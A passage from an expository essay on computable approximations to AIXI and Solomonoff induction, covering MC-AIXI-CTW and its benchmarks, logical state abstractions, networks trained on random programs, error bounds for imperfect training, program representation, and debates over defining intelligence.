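With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees, each with weight 1/2. One doesn't use the context, and the other uses the last bit. Suppose the history starts with a 0, which serves only as context, and continues 101010.

| Node | Bits seen there | $P_{\mathrm{KT}}$ |
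|---|---|---|
| Root (any context) | 101010 | 5/1,024 |
| After a 0 | 111 | 5/16 |
| After a 1 | 000 | 5/16 |

The recursion gives

$$P_w(\text{root})=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{1024}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}=\tfrac{105}{2048}\approx 0.051.$$

The tree that checks the last bit contributes 100/105 of this total, or about 95%. Since the last bit was 0, this tree gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is 1, while the other tree gives 0.5. The mixture gives 0.857. Deeper trees use the same formula at every node, and each new bit changes only the $D+1$ nodes on one path.

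The agent uses a separate context tree to predict each bit of a percept. As in AIXI, actions are part of the context, but the trees don't predict them.

### What the trees leave out

The trees leave out every program that needs to remember more than the last $D$ bits. In the largest test, the game Pacman, each cycle takes 26 bits and $D$ is 96, so the trees use less than four cycles of history. If an environment gave a reward every 50th cycle and nothing else marked the time, a short program could predict the reward by counting to 50, but these trees could learn only that a reward comes about 2% of the time. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

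The remaining guarantee covers environments whose next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles, in a way that never changes. If $D$ is large enough, the total expected squared error after $n$ cycles grows no faster than $\log n$, whereas for Solomonoff's predictor it stays bounded. The logarithm comes from estimating the probabilities at the leaves. For a tree with four leaves, this estimation adds at most about 40 bits of extra logarithmic loss after a million predictions and 80 bits after a trillion, on top of the tree's code length.

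### Planning by simulation

MC-AIXI-CTW chooses its actions with ρUCT, Veness and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Each simulation starts from the current history and, after each simulated action, samples a percept from the context trees' predictions. When the simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before, it takes random actions until the horizon $m$. The search then includes the total reward in the running average of every history along the way. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

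Within the part of the tree it has already visited, the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average reward so far after history $h$ and action $a$, $T$ counts visits, and rewards lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours actions rarely tried. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations began with action A and 10 with action B, and the scaled averages are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. With $C=1$, A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.18, so the next simulation begins with B.

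The agent also updates its context trees on the simulated percepts, so the search can take into account what the agent would learn from an action. The agent undoes these updates after each simulation. As the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimates converge to the values that expectimax would give.

The agent plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so it often misses benefits of exploration that come later. Veness and colleagues therefore make it take random actions during training. In Pacman, 37% of its actions are still random after 100,000 cycles. They also argue that if the agent planned over its whole remaining life, its average reward would approach the best possible in environments that allow recovery from every mistake. They acknowledge that this argument isn't completely rigorous.

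### Eight small tasks and Pacman

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks. In one of them, Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finding the gold and a penalty of 100 for opening the wrong door. It can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's correct location 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the reward for the gold is 30, but the agent can listen only while sitting and has to stand up before it opens a door.

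The table gives the average reward per cycle after training, with random exploration switched off. The last column is for a simpler planner that averages random simulations for each first action without building a tree.

| Task | Cycles of training | Simulations per action | Reward with ρUCT | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
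| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The scores with ρUCT are optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, but the agent needed five million cycles to reach it. The simpler planner does almost as well on most tasks, which suggests that these tasks mainly test whether the agent can learn a good model. Only Extended Tiger clearly requires planning several steps ahead.

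Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ. U-Tree groups histories into states and splits a state when a statistical test finds that its histories lead to different rewards. Active-LZ builds its model with a method from data compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both wherever they could run. Active-LZ couldn't play tic-tac-toe in reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept. U-Tree had no public version, so they wrote their own, which completed only 50,000 cycles in two days.

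Pacman was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent received only limited observations: nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough signal for the smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes the ghosts vulnerable. Nobody knows the best possible score in this version.

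These results show that one design can learn several different tasks without knowing their rules. They are only weak evidence of universality, because the researchers chose the memory depth, the horizon and the amount of exploration separately for each task. A memory of 32 to 96 bits was enough for near-optimal play in all eight small tasks.

### Questions about the history

The most recent bits are often a poor summary of the past. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) instead branch a tree on the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the infection rate has risen. The questions come from a logical language that can refer to any part of the history. Context-tree weighting uses the answers in place of recent bits, and ρUCT still does the planning.

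The agent Φ-AIXI-CTW starts with a large set of questions and keeps those that help it predict rewards. It tests them in many small random sets. Within each set, for each possible reward, it labels every combination of answers and action according to whether that reward is likely enough. It drops a question if removing it would never change a label. It keeps the questions that survive often enough across the sets.

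In four simple tasks, including a taxi problem and rock-paper-scissors, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and a similar method, PARSS. All three started with the same questions. The main test was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 links, taken from email contacts. The agent saw only test results, and many people went untested. At each step it could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population or quarantine some of the best-connected people. Positive tests, vaccinations and quarantines all reduced its reward, and ending the epidemic earned it 2 per person.

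Most of the questions the agent selected, out of 1,489, were about the infection rate and how fast it was changing. It learned to quarantine almost all the time when vaccines were weak, and to mostly vaccinate and only occasionally quarantine when they were strong. In both cases it learned to end the epidemic early, while U-Tree and PARSS didn't improve in the experiments that included them.

The choice of questions made a large difference. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues selected them with random forests, a standard machine-learning method, the agent's performance fell during training. Even with the better selection, the agent kept wasting vaccinations on people who already had the maximum immunity, because none of the 1,489 questions provided enough information to identify them.

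This agent's reward predictions are guaranteed to converge quickly only if the selected questions are enough to model the environment. The language could express many more questions, but the agent can use only those its designers generate, so anything they forget is missing from the mixture.

### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) still use random programs as the source of hypotheses, but run them before prediction begins and train a neural network to predict their output. The earlier toy machine with four kinds of program shows why this could work. Of its outputs that begin with 00, 78.6% continue with another 0. To minimize its logarithmic loss on many such outputs, a network has to predict 0 with that probability, as the Bayesian mixture does.

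With a universal machine and limits on program length, running time and output length, the ideal network computes a bounded version of $M$ that approaches $M$ as the limits grow. This holds if data is unlimited, the network is large enough to represent the mixture, and training finds the best solution.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a machine called BrainPhoque, which has seven instructions. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, begin or end a loop, and print the number. Each program ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most programs printed simple patterns, and only about 0.02% printed anything irregular. Choosing instructions with unequal probabilities raised that share to 2.5%. Sterkenburg had shown that this doesn't make the predictor less universal, but the reported networks trained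 on the original programs, whose instructions were equally likely.

They tested five kinds of network in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. These were a plain version, the LSTM, one with an added stack, and one with an added tape. The fifth was the transformer, the design behind current language models. Larger networks did better in every test.

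One experiment used data from random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn to imitate a Bayesian mixture over a very large class without being given the formula. However, on sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers' predictions quickly became poor after the first 256 bits, the length used in training, while the LSTMs did best. The same happened with the other kinds of data.

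Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues removed useless instructions from each program and used its remaining length to calculate an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. A program with 20 remaining instructions gives a limit of $20\log_2 7$, or about 56 bits. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose because many other programs may print the same output, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to $M$.

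Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on random programs could handle other data. On 15 tasks such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers, the transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. LSTMs did best on the data from suffix trees. The researchers take these results as a sign that the networks learned reusable patterns, but say they can't guarantee universality. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues likewise found that small transformers can learn several kinds of data at once but generally do poorly on kinds they haven't seen.

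The networks leave out programs that exceed the limits and anything else they failed to learn. A trained network is also a computable predictor, so by Putnam's argument it fails to predict some computable sequence.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn from examples in their input may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction loss doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length. A predictor can achieve low loss by learning statistical regularities alone, without finding short programs that generate the data. An ordinary compression program, for example, can't detect the pattern in the digits of π, even though a short program prints them. The objection leaves open whether networks learn some algorithms.

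### When training is imperfect

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much this matters. Their paper contains theorems and no experiments. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the trained predictor, and suppose the total logarithmic loss of $\rho$ on data from $\xi$ is at most $\eta$ bits above the minimum. If the true source has weight $w$ in the mixture, the total expected squared error of $\rho$, added up over all symbols, is at most

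$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

If the source has weight $2^{-20}$ and training comes within 0.01 bits of the minimum, the limit on this error is about 14 for the ideal mixture and about 11,500 for the trained predictor. For a source with weight $2^{-100}$, the second term is about $10^{28}$, so the limit is useless.

Li and Teng prove that this limit can't be improved by more than a constant factor. They take a string that the true source always prints but to which the mixture gives a probability of only $2^{-20}$. A predictor can assign probability 1/2 to each of the next 10,485 bits after this string and match the mixture everywhere else. Because the string is so rare in training, these errors add less than 0.01 bits to the average loss. On the true source, however, all 10,485 predictions are no better than chance.

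The average error over sources is much smaller. If the test draws sources with the same probabilities as training, imperfect training raises the expected squared error by at most $\eta\ln 2$, or about 0.007 in the example. A network can therefore have excellent average scores and still fail completely on a rare source. Grau-Moya and colleagues mostly report averages, so their tests can't rule out such failures.

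Li and Teng also consider tests that use different weights from the training. If no source has more than $C$ times its training weight, the extra error is at most

$$\ln 2\,\bigl(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\bigr)^2.$$

Under this formula, the choice of programming language matters again. For the ideal predictor, switching to a language with a translator of $c$ bits adds error at most proportional to $c$. For an imperfect predictor, $C$ can be as large as $4^c$, so the limit on the error grows like $c+4^c\eta$. With a translator of 1,000 bits, $4^c$ is about $10^{602}$, and no realistic training could make $\eta$ small enough to compensate.

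Designers can protect tasks they care about by including more of them in the training data. If a family of tasks makes up 10% of the training, the term with $\eta$ is at most proportional to $10\eta$, however rare the family was before. This requires knowing which tasks will matter. Designers can also penalize large losses more heavily during training. If training minimizes the average squared loss, with $\eta$ now measured in those units, $\eta/w$ in the limit becomes $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, but a new term grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

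The theorems also cover training on a limited number of sequences. The expected extra error falls exponentially as the number of sequences grows, but the rate can be extremely slow. In the proof, the rate depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If all sequences of 256 bits are possible, at least one has a probability of $2^{-256}$ or less, so the bound on the error becomes useful only after more than $10^{150}$ training sequences.

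None of these theorems covers a source that is missing from the training mixture, since $1/w$ is then infinite. Hutter's result covers sources that stay close to some hypothesis in the mixture, but Li and Teng prove no counterpart to it. They also leave open what happens when test sequences are longer than the training sequences, as in the test where the transformers failed.

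## Why representation matters again when resources are finite

A bounded agent can test only a tiny fraction of all programs, so how it writes and compares them affects what it finds. Looks and Goertzel describe four difficulties that an agent with unlimited computation can ignore: programs have no fixed size, many programs do the same thing, small edits can completely change what a program does, and the resources needed to run programs vary widely. They propose using knowledge of what programs mean. This makes some searches easier, but designers again have to decide what the agent should find easy to learn.

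### Four difficulties

Many learning methods adjust a fixed set of numbers. To fit a straight line, for instance, a learner searches a plane in which each point gives a slope and an intercept. Programs vary in length, so one may have ten instructions and another ten million, and nobody knows in advance how many a problem needs. AIXI includes programs of every length, but a bounded agent has to stop at some length, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. At a billion programs per second, trying every 30-bit string takes about a second, and trying every 60-bit string takes more than 36 years.

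Looks and Goertzel call it over-representation when many programs compute the same function. A formula that joins ten variables with "and" can list them in 3,628,800 orders without changing its meaning. Algorithmic probability adds the weights of equivalent programs, but a search that tests one formula at a time may test the same function millions of times.

Programs that look alike may behave very differently. Suppose a program starts at 0 and adds 1 until it reaches 10. If we change "adds" to "subtracts", it never stops. Conversely, two sorting programs may share almost no code and always give the same result. AIXI evaluates each program by its own output, so it doesn't rely on resemblances between programs. A bounded agent could start with a fairly good program and improve it through small edits, but this works only if programs that look alike tend to behave alike. Looks and Goertzel note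 that heuristic searches through programs are sometimes no better than random sampling.

Programs of similar length can have very different running times. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. One short program finds the hundredth by calling itself to find the two before it, and finds each of those the same way, which takes more than $10^{20}$ additions. Another keeps track of the last two numbers and needs about a hundred. AIXI's mixture weights programs only by their length. A bounded agent that waits for the slow program can't test anything else in the meantime. If it sets a time limit, it may cut off a program that would have given the right answer.

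No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent or whether a program will stop. Looks and Goertzel think this matters less to a bounded agent than one might expect, because even much easier questions can take too long to answer. A computer can in principle compare two logical formulas with 500 variables by checking every combination of inputs, but there are $2^{500}$ combinations, or about $10^{150}$. In practice, a bounded agent can treat a program that never stops like any other program that is too slow.

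### Why another language doesn't help by itself

Switching to a different universal language leaves all four difficulties in place. As Looks and Goertzel write, "in the end it will all come to the same". The new language still has programs of every length, endless ways to write each of them, and programs that never stop. It also contains a version of every old program, because a translator for the old language can be written in it.

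A bounded agent can do better in some languages than in others. Levin search's time bound is proportional to $2^{\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length in bits of the right program $p$, so a language that shortens $p$ by 20 bits lowers the bound by a factor of about a million. But the designer has to know which programs to shorten, and shortening some makes others longer.

Looks and Goertzel propose using the designer's knowledge of how the language works, which applies to every problem. For example, "x and x" always means the same as "x". An agent that treats instructions as meaningless symbols has to rediscover this by running programs, while a designer can build it in once for all problems. On this view, one universal language is better than another if it makes such rules easier to state and apply.

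### Normal forms and reductions

A normal form restricts how expressions can be written, which removes some differences that don't affect their meaning. In the normal form for logical formulas, layers of "and" and "or" alternate, and "not" appears only directly before a variable. So and(x, and(y, z)) becomes and(x, y, z), and not(and(x, not(y))) becomes or(not(x), y). Layers can nest to any depth, which avoids the enormous formulas that disjunctive normal form sometimes requires. Looks and Goertzel define similar forms for numbers, lists, functions and actions.

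Reductions simplify expressions further without changing their meaning or making them longer, and applying a reduction a second time changes nothing. For example, and(x, x, y) becomes and(x, y). For arithmetic, the agent can use the simplifier of an ordinary computer algebra system.

Rules that hold for logic may fail for actions. If x and y are facts, "x and y" means the same as "y and x", but opening a door and then walking through it is different from doing them in reverse. Looks and Goertzel therefore give actions their own versions of "and" and "or", which keep the order fixed.

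Some reductions introduce a new function for a pattern that occurs several times. Their example is a list of three products:

$$(a+p+q)\,r,\qquad (b+p+q)\,r,\qquad (c+p+q)\,r.$$

Looks and Goertzel write each operation as a name in front of its inputs, so the first product has six symbols: times, plus, a, p, q and r. With the word "list", the total is $1+3\times 6=19$. The three products differ only in a, b and c, so a function f can take over the rest:

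$$f(x)=(x+p+q)\,r.$$

The list then contains only f(a), f(b) and f(c). The definition has eight symbols (f, x, times, plus, x, p, q and r) and the new list has seven, for a total of 15. With $k$ products, the original has $1+6k$ symbols and the new version has $9+2k$. They are equally long for two products, but for a hundred products the original has 601 symbols and the new version has 209.

The shared function also makes useful edits easier to find. To replace r with s in all three products, the agent has to make three edits to the original program but only one to the new version. With three edits, the half-edited programs may perform worse than either the original or the finished one. However, Looks and Goertzel expect that finding such shared functions will take a lot of computation, though many computers could divide the work.

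Some useful changes to a program begin with a step that makes it longer without changing what it does. For example, an agent can replace x with "if true, then x, otherwise y". If it later replaces "true" with a real condition, the program can handle two cases. The number of possible steps like this grows quickly with the size of the program, so the agent needs a way to choose promising ones. Looks and Goertzel hypothesize that designers can program this ability or that the agent can learn it.

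They also outline a way to measure how well a representation suits a bounded agent. Suppose the agent may face any of 1,000 equally likely problems. A representation where programs of up to 50 symbols come close enough to the desired behavior on 900 of the problems is better than one where they do so on only 100. Running time and memory can count as part of the behavior. A good representation should also give similar programs similar behavior.

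This measure depends on which problems are likely, which Looks and Goertzel leave open. They accept that complex programs will require fairly strong assumptions about which problems are likely, noting that human intelligence also evolved for particular kinds of environment. Their evidence was limited. An earlier version of the paper, *A Representation of Programs for Learning and Reasoning* (2008), mentions successful tests on logical formulas and toy problems, such as guiding an artificial ant along a trail. But they had shown that a normal form makes similarly written programs behave more alike only in the case of logical formulas.

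### Neural networks as a description language

In 2009, Looks and Goertzel dismissed recurrent neural networks as opaque and inefficient. Few people then expected neural networks to become the main way of building general AI systems, but transformers have, and they also write conventional programs. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. The complaint about opacity has held up better than the one about inefficiency, since a network's weights are still much harder to read than a program.

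Networks avoid some of the four difficulties. A given network has a fixed number of weights, a small change to them usually changes the output only a little, and the amount of computation needed to process an input is predictable. Over-representation remains, because exchanging two internal units along with their connections leaves the output the same. It is also less clear what should count as a short program in a network. If each weight takes 32 bits, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits to write down, even if it computes a very simple rule.

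Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, address this question with the minimum description length principle. It recommends the model that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. Suppose a sender and a receiver both know the inputs $X$, and the sender wants to transmit the labels $Y$. The sender first describes a model $h$ and then uses its predictions to encode the labels, which takes

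$$-\log_2\alpha(h)-\log_2 p(Y\mid X;h)$$

bits in total. Here $\alpha(h)$ is the model's prior probability. A thousand labels from fair coin flips take 1,000 bits, but if a 50-bit rule predicts every label with certainty, 50 bits are enough.

The result depends on the prior, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine. Shaw and colleagues call a code universal if, for every dataset, it is at least as short as any other code of this kind, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the data. No single transformer can provide such a code, because its number of layers and input length are finite. But they prove that a series of ever larger transformers can approach this standard.

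To do this, they choose weights that make the transformer imitate a universal Turing machine. They store the program in trainable inputs placed before the real input. More layers allow more steps, and more trainable inputs allow longer programs and more memory. Under the prior, a network that runs a $k$-bit program has a $k$-bit description. This makes transformer weights a programming language with a guarantee like that of the invariance theorem.

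This prior excludes all other networks, so it is of little use for ordinary training. Shaw and colleagues construct a second code that favors weights clustered around a few shared values, and prove that it can have the same guarantee. Standard training methods can try to minimize the code length. They tested the code on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. They also set one network's weights by hand.

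| Initial weights | Training goal | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Accurate predictions | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Short total description | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Short total description | About 870 | 100% | 100% |

The goal of a short description favors the network that learned the general rule, whose description is more than 3,000 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find that network. In a simpler experiment, Shaw and colleagues found that the clusters of weights merged into one during training, which is one possible cause. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies only to the shortest possible description, and only up to a constant that may matter for real datasets. Imitating a Turing machine also wastes a transformer's ability to do many calculations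 at once.

How a designer describes the weights also makes a large difference. One method rounds the weights, reuses them in every layer, and chooses how many extra inputs to use. With room for a million extra inputs, a 1,000-bit program takes about 1,020 bits to describe, plus a constant. Without these three measures, the limit on the description's length grows with the size of the network, however simple the function is.

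### Does the ideal guide practice?

Hutter argues that AIXI gives AI research a precise problem to solve. Unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial, but it wouldn't be enough to build a machine that drives a car, because nobody has defined exactly what that task requires. AIXI supplies a general definition, leaving "(mere) computational questions". Hutter suggests deriving more specialized methods from it, as researchers had done with universal induction. Shaw and colleagues say Solomonoff's theory inspired one such method, minimum description length.

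Hutter also sees limits to this approach. To reduce computation, he recommends giving practical systems special-purpose methods from the start. A robot that knows nothing might work perfectly until its battery ran out, and so never get a chance to learn to recharge. It needs some built-in ability to survive, like an animal's reflexes.

The total weight of all halting programs is a number whose first $n$ binary digits contain the answers to about $2^n$ undecidable questions. Hutter speculates that evolution, with its enormous computing power, could have stored similar information in our genes. If human reasoning depends on such information, nobody could derive an efficient intelligent program from a simple definition of intelligence.

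Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the upper bound of the scale on which they place future AI systems. They point out that the right comparison for AIXI is a training method, not a trained model, unless AIXI also receives the training data. A specialized method may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually does better as the range of tasks grows.

An upper bound is little help in choosing a method. AIXI's score is uncomputable, so nobody can measure how far a real system falls short of it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which isn't a direct guide to building a modern engine. They add that universal AI has arguably not been the main source of recent progress. Brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily, and most advances in search have come from better heuristics and better assumptions about where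 to look.

Genewein and colleagues see a possible recipe in the theory: train a very large predictor on varied data, then add planning. They call the supporting arguments neither complete nor conclusive, although the recipe resembles how developers build current systems.

Sterkenburg asks separately whether the ideal describes what machine learning researchers are doing and whether they should try to approximate it. He thinks the description is empty, since even a bad method can count as an approximation. The advice seems to him to amount to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether this required so much mathematics. No computable approximation keeps the ideal's guarantee, so we can't use the guarantee to judge which approximation is better.

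Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that neural networks with random weights are more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's predictor. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting, but thinks it reveals a preference for one kind of simplicity, and that researchers should ask which data this preference suits.

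I think Sterkenburg is right that universality can't decide between two bounded methods. But the theory has been a useful source of methods, and it can show what a method is missing. In the parity experiment, for instance, the description length showed that training had missed a much better network. The researchers could tell only because they already knew the rule and had built that network by hand.

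### Limited resources as part of the definition

The computer scientist Pei Wang objects to the ideal itself. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that adaptation here refers more to effort than to results. An intelligent system makes the best use of what it has, but may still fail.

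Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of a conventional program that takes three seconds to solve a problem. After two seconds the user has nothing, and waiting another four seconds brings no improvement. In Wang's view, an intelligent system must be able to handle new goals and deadlines at any time, even when it lacks the knowledge or time to handle them well. Some methods already deal with limited time, and others with limited memory or incomplete knowledge. Wang thinks these limits are aspects of one problem, which researchers should solve as a whole.

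AIXI isn't intelligent by this definition, because its resources are unlimited. Wang also observes that people don't usually call a system intelligent for solving a problem by going through every possibility, which is how AIXI plans.

Legg and Hutter had rejected this kind of definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), calling resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful form of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. We also wouldn't consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency, or getting as much intelligence as possible from a given amount of computation, as a separate goal.

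Wang replies that a theory can leave out details but not a defining feature. Systems with limited and unlimited resources work in fundamentally different ways, and a limited system doesn't necessarily come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree that Wang's condition avoids a weakness of AIXI, its almost exclusive focus on solving tasks, but they think a definition should also refer to what a system can do.

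Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence", but Wang's claim about growing resources can be tested mathematically, and the results are mixed. A direct approximation of the nearly optimal, limit-computable version of AIXI approaches AIXI's value as its computing time grows, but AIXItl can fail to do so if its proof system can't verify any program. Looks and Goertzel accept Wang's assumption and still take algorithmic probability as the ideal to approximate, so their approach depends on finding bounded methods for which that ideal remains relevant.
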